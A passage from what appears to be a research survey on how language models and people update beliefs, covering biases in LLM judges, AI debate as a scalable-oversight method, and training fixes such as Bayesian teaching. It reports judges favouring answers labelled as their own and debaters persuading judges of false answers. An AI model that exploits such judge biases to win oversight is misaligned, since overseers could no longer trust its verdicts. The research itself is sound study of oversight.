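These changes may not be excessive. The older model was right about half the time, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the other categories, it was twice as likely to give a label when that label was correct as when another category was. GPT-4.1 should then have switched to the label only when, from the message alone, it thought its own verdict less than twice as likely as the label. But it wasn't told how accurate the labels were, and because every label in the test was false, following one could only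 lower accuracy. A test that also included true labels would show whether following the labels raises accuracy overall. Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier verdict prevented the loss of accuracy on the messages with false labels, but did not reduce the drop in a test with numerical scores.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether claims about popular opinion sway judges, for example by adding a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Five of the eight typed decision models showed a clear bias towards the answer said to be more popular, and none of the 2026 LLM judges did. Every decision model moved further when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%, as it should if it treated the claim as evidence. The prompt told the judges to ignore order, length and names, but not other people's opinions.

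Letting copies of a model discuss the answers before judging them can also make their judgments less consistent. When Feng and colleagues tried this with two Qwen3 models, inconsistency rose in three of four tests, in the worst case from 13% to 33%. Panels of different models that voted separately were slightly more consistent than their best member.

### Length, style and authorship

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model family. In PRIMEAPE, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did in 60.2%, though a longer answer may simply be better. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points. Judging in both orders doesn't remove these preferences. They are faults in how a judge values an answer rather than errors in updating, because length and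 style are part of the answer being judged.

A label naming an answer's author adds information to the context without changing the answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the label's effect from that of the answer itself by having ten models choose story ideas, 20 at a time, from a shared list of 200. The wording of the ideas was fixed, so a selection could not reflect the writing style of the model that made it. The researchers adjusted for differences in quality and severity, and excluded two judges that each gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. After these steps, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections when the prompt did not name an author.

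They then labelled selections of similar quality as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, whoever had made them, and all ten judges showed a bias in this direction. The label should have added very little information, because the judge could see the whole selection, even if a strong model's work is probably better than that of an unnamed model, which could be much weaker. The result resembles the extra confidence that models place in an answer when the transcript presents it as their own.

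## Models as judges of debates in scalable oversight

Scalable oversight covers methods for a weaker human or model to supervise a stronger AI system. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, but this stops working once the judges can't tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which answer is right. The verdicts serve as the training signal.

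A debate judge usually can't check the answers directly, so it has to update on what the debaters say. The argument for debate goes like this:

1. Training rewards each debater for winning, which encourages it to expose flaws in the other's case.
2. A lie is easier to refute than to tell convincingly, so the debater with the true answer can make the better case.
3. The judge moves towards the truth when both sides argue well.
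4. The true answer therefore tends to win, and training on the verdicts rewards honesty.

Biased updating threatens the claim that the judge moves towards the truth. For a judge with accurate likelihoods, that claim is a theorem. Let A be the true answer, B the false one and E the whole transcript. The average log likelihood ratio in favour of the truth is:

Σ P(E given A) × log [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

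This is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. On average, the judge's log-odds move towards the truth whatever its prior, unless debates look the same whichever answer is correct. A single debate can still mislead the judge. The judge also needs to know how strong a case a skilled debater can make for a false answer, which is hard when the debater is more capable than the judge.

### How updating errors would change the verdict

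Suppose a judge initially gives the true answer a probability of 30%. The arguments for the true answer have a likelihood ratio of 6 in its favour, and the arguments for the false answer have a ratio of 2 against the true one. The judge should end at 56% and switch to the true answer, but any of the errors in this table would leave it with the wrong verdict.

| Judge's error | Odds on the true answer | Probability |
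| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/7 × 6 / 2 | 56% |
| Under-reaction: half weight on all arguments | 3/7 × √6 / √2 | 43% |
| Asymmetric updating: half weight on arguments against its current view | 3/7 × √6 / 2 | 34% |
| Choice-supportive bias: seeing its first answer doubles the odds on it | 3/7 × 6 / 2 / 2 | 39% |
| Recency: double weight on the last speaker, who defends the false answer | 3/7 × 6 / 4 | 39% |
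| Deference: an uninformative opinion for the false answer counts as a ratio of 3 | 3/7 × 6 / 2 / 3 | 30% |

Anchoring would have a similar effect to deference, because the judge would treat something uninformative as evidence. Over-reaction wouldn't change this verdict, but when a debate happens to be misleading, it can make a judge abandon a correct answer it should have kept.

### People before and after a debate

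Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded judges' answers before and after a debate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two specific statements, one consistent with each general statement. In the aircraft example, these were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the specific statements over three rounds, and the judge answered again.

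In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements, and the judge could ask it questions. The model defended each statement in separate runs, so it argued for the wrong one about half the time. The last two columns give changed answers as a share of everyone in the group.

| Condition and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
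| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

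The overall gain from debate was statistically significant, but the gains within the two belief groups were not. Debate corrected 35% of initially wrong answers and overturned 11% of initially right ones. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, changed wrong and right answers at similar rates (41% and 44%). It also raised people's average confidence more, from 57% to 73%, compared with 58% to 68% for debate.

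The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. This group started below chance, and people who guess unluckily at first tend to do better on a second try. Another 232 people read debates from the same set before discussing them with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion. Fifty-eight people went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, an imbalance that chance would very rarely produce.

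The researchers also put 216 of these people into groups of three and took majority votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, so voting added about as much as expected.

It is less clear whether a correction carries over to related questions. When 89 other people answered a question about a different subtopic after the debate, 58.4% were right, which is not significantly better than chance.

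### Judges with strong views on contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters in one condition and a single adviser in the other. It had reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions in both conditions.

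| Judges' prior views | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Sceptical judges were only 4.7 points more accurate after debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate, so the gap between the two methods was larger for mainstream judges. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

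Even with one adviser, these judges could to some extent tell good arguments from bad ones. When the adviser opposed their first answer, they gave up 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones. The participants in the 2026 study showed no such difference, perhaps because their adviser had no sources to cite.

### An adviser who is usually right

An adviser who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat. In practice, a judge would usually know the stronger model's answer and expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore told people that a model, which was right on 75% of the questions, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The study tested simple forms of help rather than full debates.

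In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. This group's final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the gain from talking to the model did not differ significantly between the groups. Copying the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, reading both sides helped when the model was wrong.

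People who had read both sides also moved less towards the model's answer, by an average of 1.07 in log-odds compared with 1.60 for the others. On a two-option question, an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, which justifies a shift of 1.10. By this benchmark, the people who read both sides moved by almost exactly the right amount and the others moved too far. The benchmark is imperfect because nobody had told the participants the 75% figure, and the conversations contained evidence beyond the answer. The group that moved further also had better Brier scores, so its larger shift wasn't necessarily an error.

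In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received model-written suggestions for what to look up, but these did not help. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

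That is difficult to defend as good updating. If readers have accurate likelihoods, their log-odds on a wrong answer should fall on average, whatever their prior. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, meaning that people counted support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. The sources may also partly explain it, because if the model tends to be wrong where online sources are misleading, careful readers will be misled too. Only ten people researched the questions without seeing the model's answer, too few to separate the two explanations.

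### Presentation effects in human judges

If judges respond to how a case sounds as well as to its evidence, winning a debate is a weaker sign of being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known solutions. Each debate had six speeches, with one model accusing the guilty suspect and another accusing an innocent one. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to trigger one of four biases. They altered the case against the guilty suspect in some debates and the case against the innocent one in others, which separates the effect of presentation from the effect of the truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate, either altered or unaltered.

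Overall, the alterations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

| Bias | Shift towards the altered side | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooking fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Trust in jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

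None of the four effects was significant on its own, and they did not detectably differ in size. The experiment therefore supports a general effect but does not show which biases produced it.

The 8.6 points are also not an estimate for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge may be right to count.

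People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the guilty suspect spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but it could come from differences between the stories. The order was fixed within each story, so the debater accusing the guilty suspect always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two.

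By these figures, only about half of all verdicts were right, which is no better than chance. The cases were hard by design, because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Still, arguing for the true answer gave a debater little or no advantage.

### Model judges with no assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to eight models, all much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. The table covers the five proprietary models when the prompt assigned no belief.

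| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |

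Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.044, compared with p = 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's decline). Both p-values are probably too low, because the test treats the two orderings of each debate as independent judgements.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy and read nearly the same debates, yet Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 17 correct answers and GPT-5.2 only two. This contrast is more convincing than either result alone. Claude Sonnet 4 may have over-reacted to opposing advice, as Kumaran and colleagues found other models do, but the researchers would need to know how strong the arguments were to confirm this.

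Three small open models also lost accuracy. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, Llama 3.1 8B from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, though only Gemma's fall was significant. Much of the loss came from position bias. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's arguments came first and 42.4% when they came second, so the arbitrary order determined whether the debate helped or harmed its accuracy. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for this bias using assigned beliefs, order had no significant effect.

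### Model judges with assigned beliefs

The proprietary models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers needed another way to study judges that start out wrong. They wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions and told the model to answer authentically from that perspective, but to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

| Judge | Assigned belief | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
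| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | True | 86.4% | 99.5% | 0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% | 5.6% | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | True | 89.9% | 94.9% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | False | 17.7% | 26.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0% |
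| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% | 20.2% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | True | 99.0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | False | 6.1% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 6.1% |

Averaged over the two beliefs, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief they were assigned. Instruction-following explains GPT-5.2's shift better than belief entrenchment does, because the same debates could persuade it when it had no assigned belief. Without one, it corrected 13 answers and abandoned only two correct ones.

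When GPT-5.2 was assigned a belief, it may have used the debate to work out which specific statement fitted its role. The debates made this easy because each debater had to argue consistently from one of the two general views. GPT-5.2's agreement with the assigned belief rose by 13 points when the belief was true and by 11 points when it was false, roughly as expected if the model was following instructions in both cases. These results are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat a false belief of its own.

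The researchers also had panels of judges with assigned beliefs discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models. Those judges also had varied demographic personas, so the gain may not come from mixing models.

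### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

Debate experiments usually treat defending a false answer as lying, although a debater might believe the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) first asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which the models' answers stayed the same under rewording. The models then debated each other on both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

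All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is hard. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the debaters' views, it rated the arguments debaters made against their own views as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even though the debaters and the order of their arguments varied. If the judge shares most of its moral views with the other models, a debater defending its own view is usually defending the judge's too, and can win with a worse argument. To test this, the researchers would have to record the judge's view before each debate. They could not measure whether the judge moved towards the truth, because these questions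 have no agreed answer.

### Comparing people with models

The 2026 study's data don't allow a fair comparison of how well people and models update, though its title suggests that people do it better. The people held their own beliefs and got about half the questions right at the start. Apart from the small open ones, the models either had beliefs written into their prompts or got at least 84% of the questions right at the start.

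Starting accuracy matters because a judge that is nearly always right has far more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Among the 324 people, debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and overturned 16% of right ones. By the break-even formula for objections to a model's answer, a judge with these rates gains from debate only if its initial accuracy is below 69%. At an initial accuracy of 85%, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 8 points, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4 lost. A rise in accuracy for the people and a fall for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore aren't enough to show which is the better judge. The calculation doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 is better, because people who knew 85% of the answers would presumably hold them more firmly than people who were guessing.

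Rahman and colleagues compared people and models on the same claims. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. When its prompt gave it a persona based on one of the human judges, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. These figures only measure accuracy after the debate, and GPT-4o may already have known many facts about COVID-19, so they don't show how much the debate changed its answers.

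A fairer test would use questions that neither people nor models can answer in advance. Carro and colleagues point to 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Model judges in those experiments started near chance, and debate helped them. Prior knowledge could therefore plausibly explain why several models gained nothing in the 2026 study, but it can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 responded so differently to the same arguments.

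## Training and procedures that bring updating closer to the Bayesian standard

Remedies for biased updating change the prompt, the procedure around the model, or the model's weights. The easiest is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to ignore an earlier score. Procedural changes include swapping the order of two answers, letting the model run code, keeping a written belief state, and filtering out revisions that the measurements don't support. Training methods such as BayesSFT and BayesDPO change the weights to reduce deference to users.

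### Testing a remedy from both sides

Suppose a model starts at 50% and treats every piece of evidence as if it had a likelihood ratio of 4, so any single piece moves it to 80%. One remedy halves every shift in log-odds, and another doubles it.

| Evidence | Correct posterior | Model | After halving | After doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant, likelihood ratio 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 94% |
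| Strong, likelihood ratio 16 | 94% | 80% | 67% | 94% |

Halving cuts the error on irrelevant evidence from 30 points to 17, but raises the error on strong evidence from 14 points to 27. A researcher who tested halving only with random numbers or empty objections would report that it works. The underlying fault is that the model responds to both kinds of evidence in the same way, and neither remedy fixes this. A fair test needs some evidence that deserves a large update and some that deserves none, and a good remedy widens the gap between the model's responses to them.

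Models also differ in whether they update too little or too much. The best model that Imran and colleagues tabulated updated 0.48 times as far as its own likelihoods implied, so halving its updates would reduce that to 0.24. The reasoning models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* over-reacted on every dataset, so halving their updates might help.

That study partly relied on the excess-movement statistic, which needs no correct answer. It compares how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. For a single update on a true-or-false claim, with the usual definitions, it works out as:

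excess movement = (2 × prior − 1) × (prior − posterior)

This is zero for every update from 50%, so the model in the table would pass with or without either remedy.

### Instructions in the prompt

In their test with marketing messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions. One told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts, and the other told it to analyse the message step by step. These totals combine the 222 messages that the older model had sorted wrongly with the 219 that it had sorted correctly:

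| Instruction | Correct, no label shown | Correct, false label shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 215 (49%) | 175 (40%) |
| Analyse step by step | 231 (52%) | 187 (42%) |
| Disregard earlier verdicts | 229 (52%) | 213 (48%) |

Removing the label worked at least as well as the warning to disregard it. With no label shown, GPT-4.1 corrected 82 of the older model's errors when given the step-by-step instruction, up from 48 without it. But on the messages that the older model had sorted correctly, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's correct verdicts from 167 to 149.

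When GPT-4.1 scored a summary after seeing a low earlier score, its rating fell by 0.43 points with no instruction, 0.46 with a warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the rating, but that sensitivity to size was the most defensible part of the model's response.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without a manipulation such as an irrelevant number. A score of 1 means the manipulation moved the answer across the whole scale in the direction typical of people. The average score for anchoring was 0.163, and no model became reliably less susceptible to the manipulations as it wrote more reasoning. However, the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan requested.

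Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average (p = 0.057). Framing the same options as gains or losses shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction to the human bias, with a score of −0.336. An instruction designed to counteract the human bias could therefore make these models' bias worse.

Psychologists often ask people to consider the opposite of what they believe, and *Could you be wrong* (2025) turns this technique into a prompt for language models. A similar instruction barely changed the Martingale Scores that He and colleagues measured. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tried another technique from psychology, comparing alternatives side by side. ChatGPT agents had imitated people's aversion to losses when they accepted or rejected lotteries one at a time. When the agents judged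 all six lotteries together, the imitation was evident only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so expected value gave no reason to accept or reject.

Language models acting as judges can improve when the prompt names the bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B on a test of authority bias from 51% to 75%. Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict and then decide again worked best in most combinations of model and bias. But if the authorities in such a test are always misleading, a judge that dismissed every authority would also score well.

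Telling models to update as Bayesians did not stop order effects in the Old Bailey trials. Spelling out the steps may work better. In a small pilot, Jhang had GPT-4o mini write down a prior, how far the evidence should shift it, and a final estimate. The model's average error on probability problems told as stories fell from 10.9 points to 6.4, though each condition had only four problems.

### Asking for several estimates

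People can sometimes improve an estimate by making another one and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar method, in which a model gives five estimates with weights that add up to 1, and software calculates the weighted average. In one example, the model is told that Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and it estimates how likely he is to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's five estimates ran from 0.5% to 5% and had a weighted average of 1.9%. When asked for a single estimate, it answered 2%.

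The main study covered six model configurations and five kinds of bias:

| Test | Effect of asking for five estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Anchoring on a random number | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b |
| Probability of an outcome that the prompt says has happened | Error rose by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b but fell by 4.2 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Combining base rates with test results | Error rose by 1.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3-8B, and fell slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol |
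| Rating "A and B" as more likely than "B" | No confirmed change |
| Favouring the status quo or a default | No confirmed change |

Eleven of the 45 preregistered tests confirmed an effect in one direction, though some of the 45 measured the biases themselves rather than the new format. Only the harm to gpt-oss-120b in the second row clearly exceeded the smallest effect that Jhang had decided in advance would matter. This harm may occur because the right answer there is 100%, the highest possible probability, so any spread among the five estimates pulls their average below it.

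Jhang also tested advice that should influence the answer, because it came from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Asking for five estimates weakened the advice's influence in gpt-oss-120b and in both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test with only irrelevant labels and numbers would not have revealed this drawback.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. Let b be the shared error, σ² the variance of each estimate's own error, r the correlation between those errors and n the number of estimates. Then:

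expected squared error of the average = b² + σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If the bias b and the standard deviation σ are both 10 points, a single estimate is typically off by 14.1 points. Averaging five independent estimates reduces this to 11.0, but averaging more can't bring it below 10, because the bias remains. Five estimates in one answer aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. If the correlation r between them is 0.8, averaging five reduces the typical error only to 13.6.

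If an anchor raises all five estimates by 10 points, their average also rises by 10 points. The large drop in Qwen3-8B's anchoring therefore probably came from the request for five estimates, which made a model that would have repeated the anchor write down other numbers as well. A later experiment also suggests that the request matters more than the arithmetic. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points, while applying those weights to the same estimates changed the measures by less than 0.1. Judging two answers in both orders works better against position bias because swapping the answers reverses the direction of the error.

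### Leaving the update to a formula

A system can have the model assess the evidence and let ordinary code calculate the posterior. Filbry and colleagues suggest that reasoning and code may make such systems unnecessary, but their evidence is strongest for problems where the prompt supplies every probability.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) gives an example where updating by formula greatly changed the result. GPT-4o gave a probability of 96% to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After reading new experimental evidence, it answered 51%, as if it had dropped its prior. A formula that combined the prior with GPT-4o's judgements of the evidence gave 74%, which is about what weighting the 96% and 51% equally would produce. Giving the evidence twice as much weight as the prior would produce 66%. The formula keeps the prior from disappearing, but somebody still has to decide how much the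 evidence should count.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that gives a model one piece of evidence at a time, without the others or the current forecast. The model labels how strongly that piece supports each outcome, and code converts the labels into likelihoods and combines them with a prior. The code can also recalculate the forecast with any one piece left out, which shows how much that piece contributed. The system did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a single prompt containing the same evidence. A similar method in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* did worse than a written belief state, which is a stronger baseline than a single prompt.

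Two of LEAP's safeguards could cause under-reaction. To prevent double counting, it groups evidence from a common source and keeps one item per group. This is right for exact copies, but if five related articles are worth two independent reports, it discards half their weight. For numerical forecasts with a prior based on past data, LEAP discards any item that points to a value more than four standard deviations from the prior mean. This removes misread numbers but could also remove an accurate report of a market crash, so a test should include some real shocks.

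### Bayesian teaching

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate an ideal reasoner. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible users has a different set of preferences, which the model has to infer from the user's choices.

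The Bayesian Assistant, the ideal reasoner, starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each choice. It picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Untrained models mostly stopped improving after the first round. Three small models ended at 37% or 38%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Telling models to reason step by step did not meaningfully improve their performance.

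Qiu and colleagues then trained the three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, the examples contained the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. The researchers also tested the trained models on hotels and online shopping without further training. The table gives the average final accuracy of the three models.

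| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Online shopping | 52% | 63% | 71% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's imperfect guesses works better than training on correct answers because the guesses are less noisy training targets. They depend only on information in the context, whereas the correct answer also depends on user preferences that can't all be known after one round. With unlimited examples, the two kinds of training should produce roughly the same behavior, because the best prediction of a user's choice from the available evidence is the Bayesian one.

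The trained models also did well on a form of the two-sided test. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice reveals a lot about how much price matters, while a choice between flights that differ in every way reveals less about any one preference. The untrained Gemma model did not respond to this difference. The version trained on correct answers did, and the Bayesian-trained version responded considerably more.

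Results with 500 real people were more mixed. The Bayesian-trained models improved from round to round, but they clearly outperformed the untrained models only in some model families. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often behave as if everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a good guess for real travellers but a poor one for the simulated users, who are as likely to prefer high prices as low ones, so training on the simulated users may have weakened a sensible prior.

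### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

Tsvilodub and colleagues investigated why the trained models still fall short of the ideal. They decoded the Gemma model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity and gave it to a program that calculated expected values exactly and chose the flight with the highest one. If the model were using its beliefs badly, the program should do much better than the model.

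| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Model matches the ideal recommendation | Calculator using the model's beliefs matches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

Perfect use of the decoded beliefs would add only 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained model, compared with 9 for the other model. Most of the Bayesian-trained model's remaining errors therefore come from its beliefs, which is the limit described in the paper's title, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. However, the decoder is imperfect and may account for some of the apparent error in the beliefs.

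The trained model resembles a Bayesian in other ways. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change its accuracy, and when it was wrong, it usually favoured the ideal reasoner's second choice over its third. But it put more probability on its preferred flight than the ideal reasoner did, so its recommendations are more reliable than the probabilities it assigns to them.

### Training probabilities and decisions separately

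Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B directly on probabilities. The model estimated the chance of an event from data tables, weather reports or clinical notes, and its reward was:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct posterior)²

The training also rewarded good decisions, because an error in a probability matters only if it changes what someone does. If the penalty is 7 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed case, the model should act when the probability is above 70%. A model that states 60% when the correct figure is 80% would then fail to act when it should. If both penalties are 5, the threshold is 50% and the same error doesn't change the decision.

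Training a model on probabilities made its probabilities more accurate but improved its decisions in a separate chat much less. Training it on decisions improved those but hardly changed its probabilities, which suggests that it learned to map evidence directly to actions. Splitting the training examples between the two tasks improved both. Training the model to state a probability and then act on it also helped, but the benefit shrank when the model had to decide without seeing the probability it had stated. The results were broadly similar for Llama 3.1 8B. Developers who make a model's probabilities more accurate therefore still need to test its decisions, in the format in which people will use the model.
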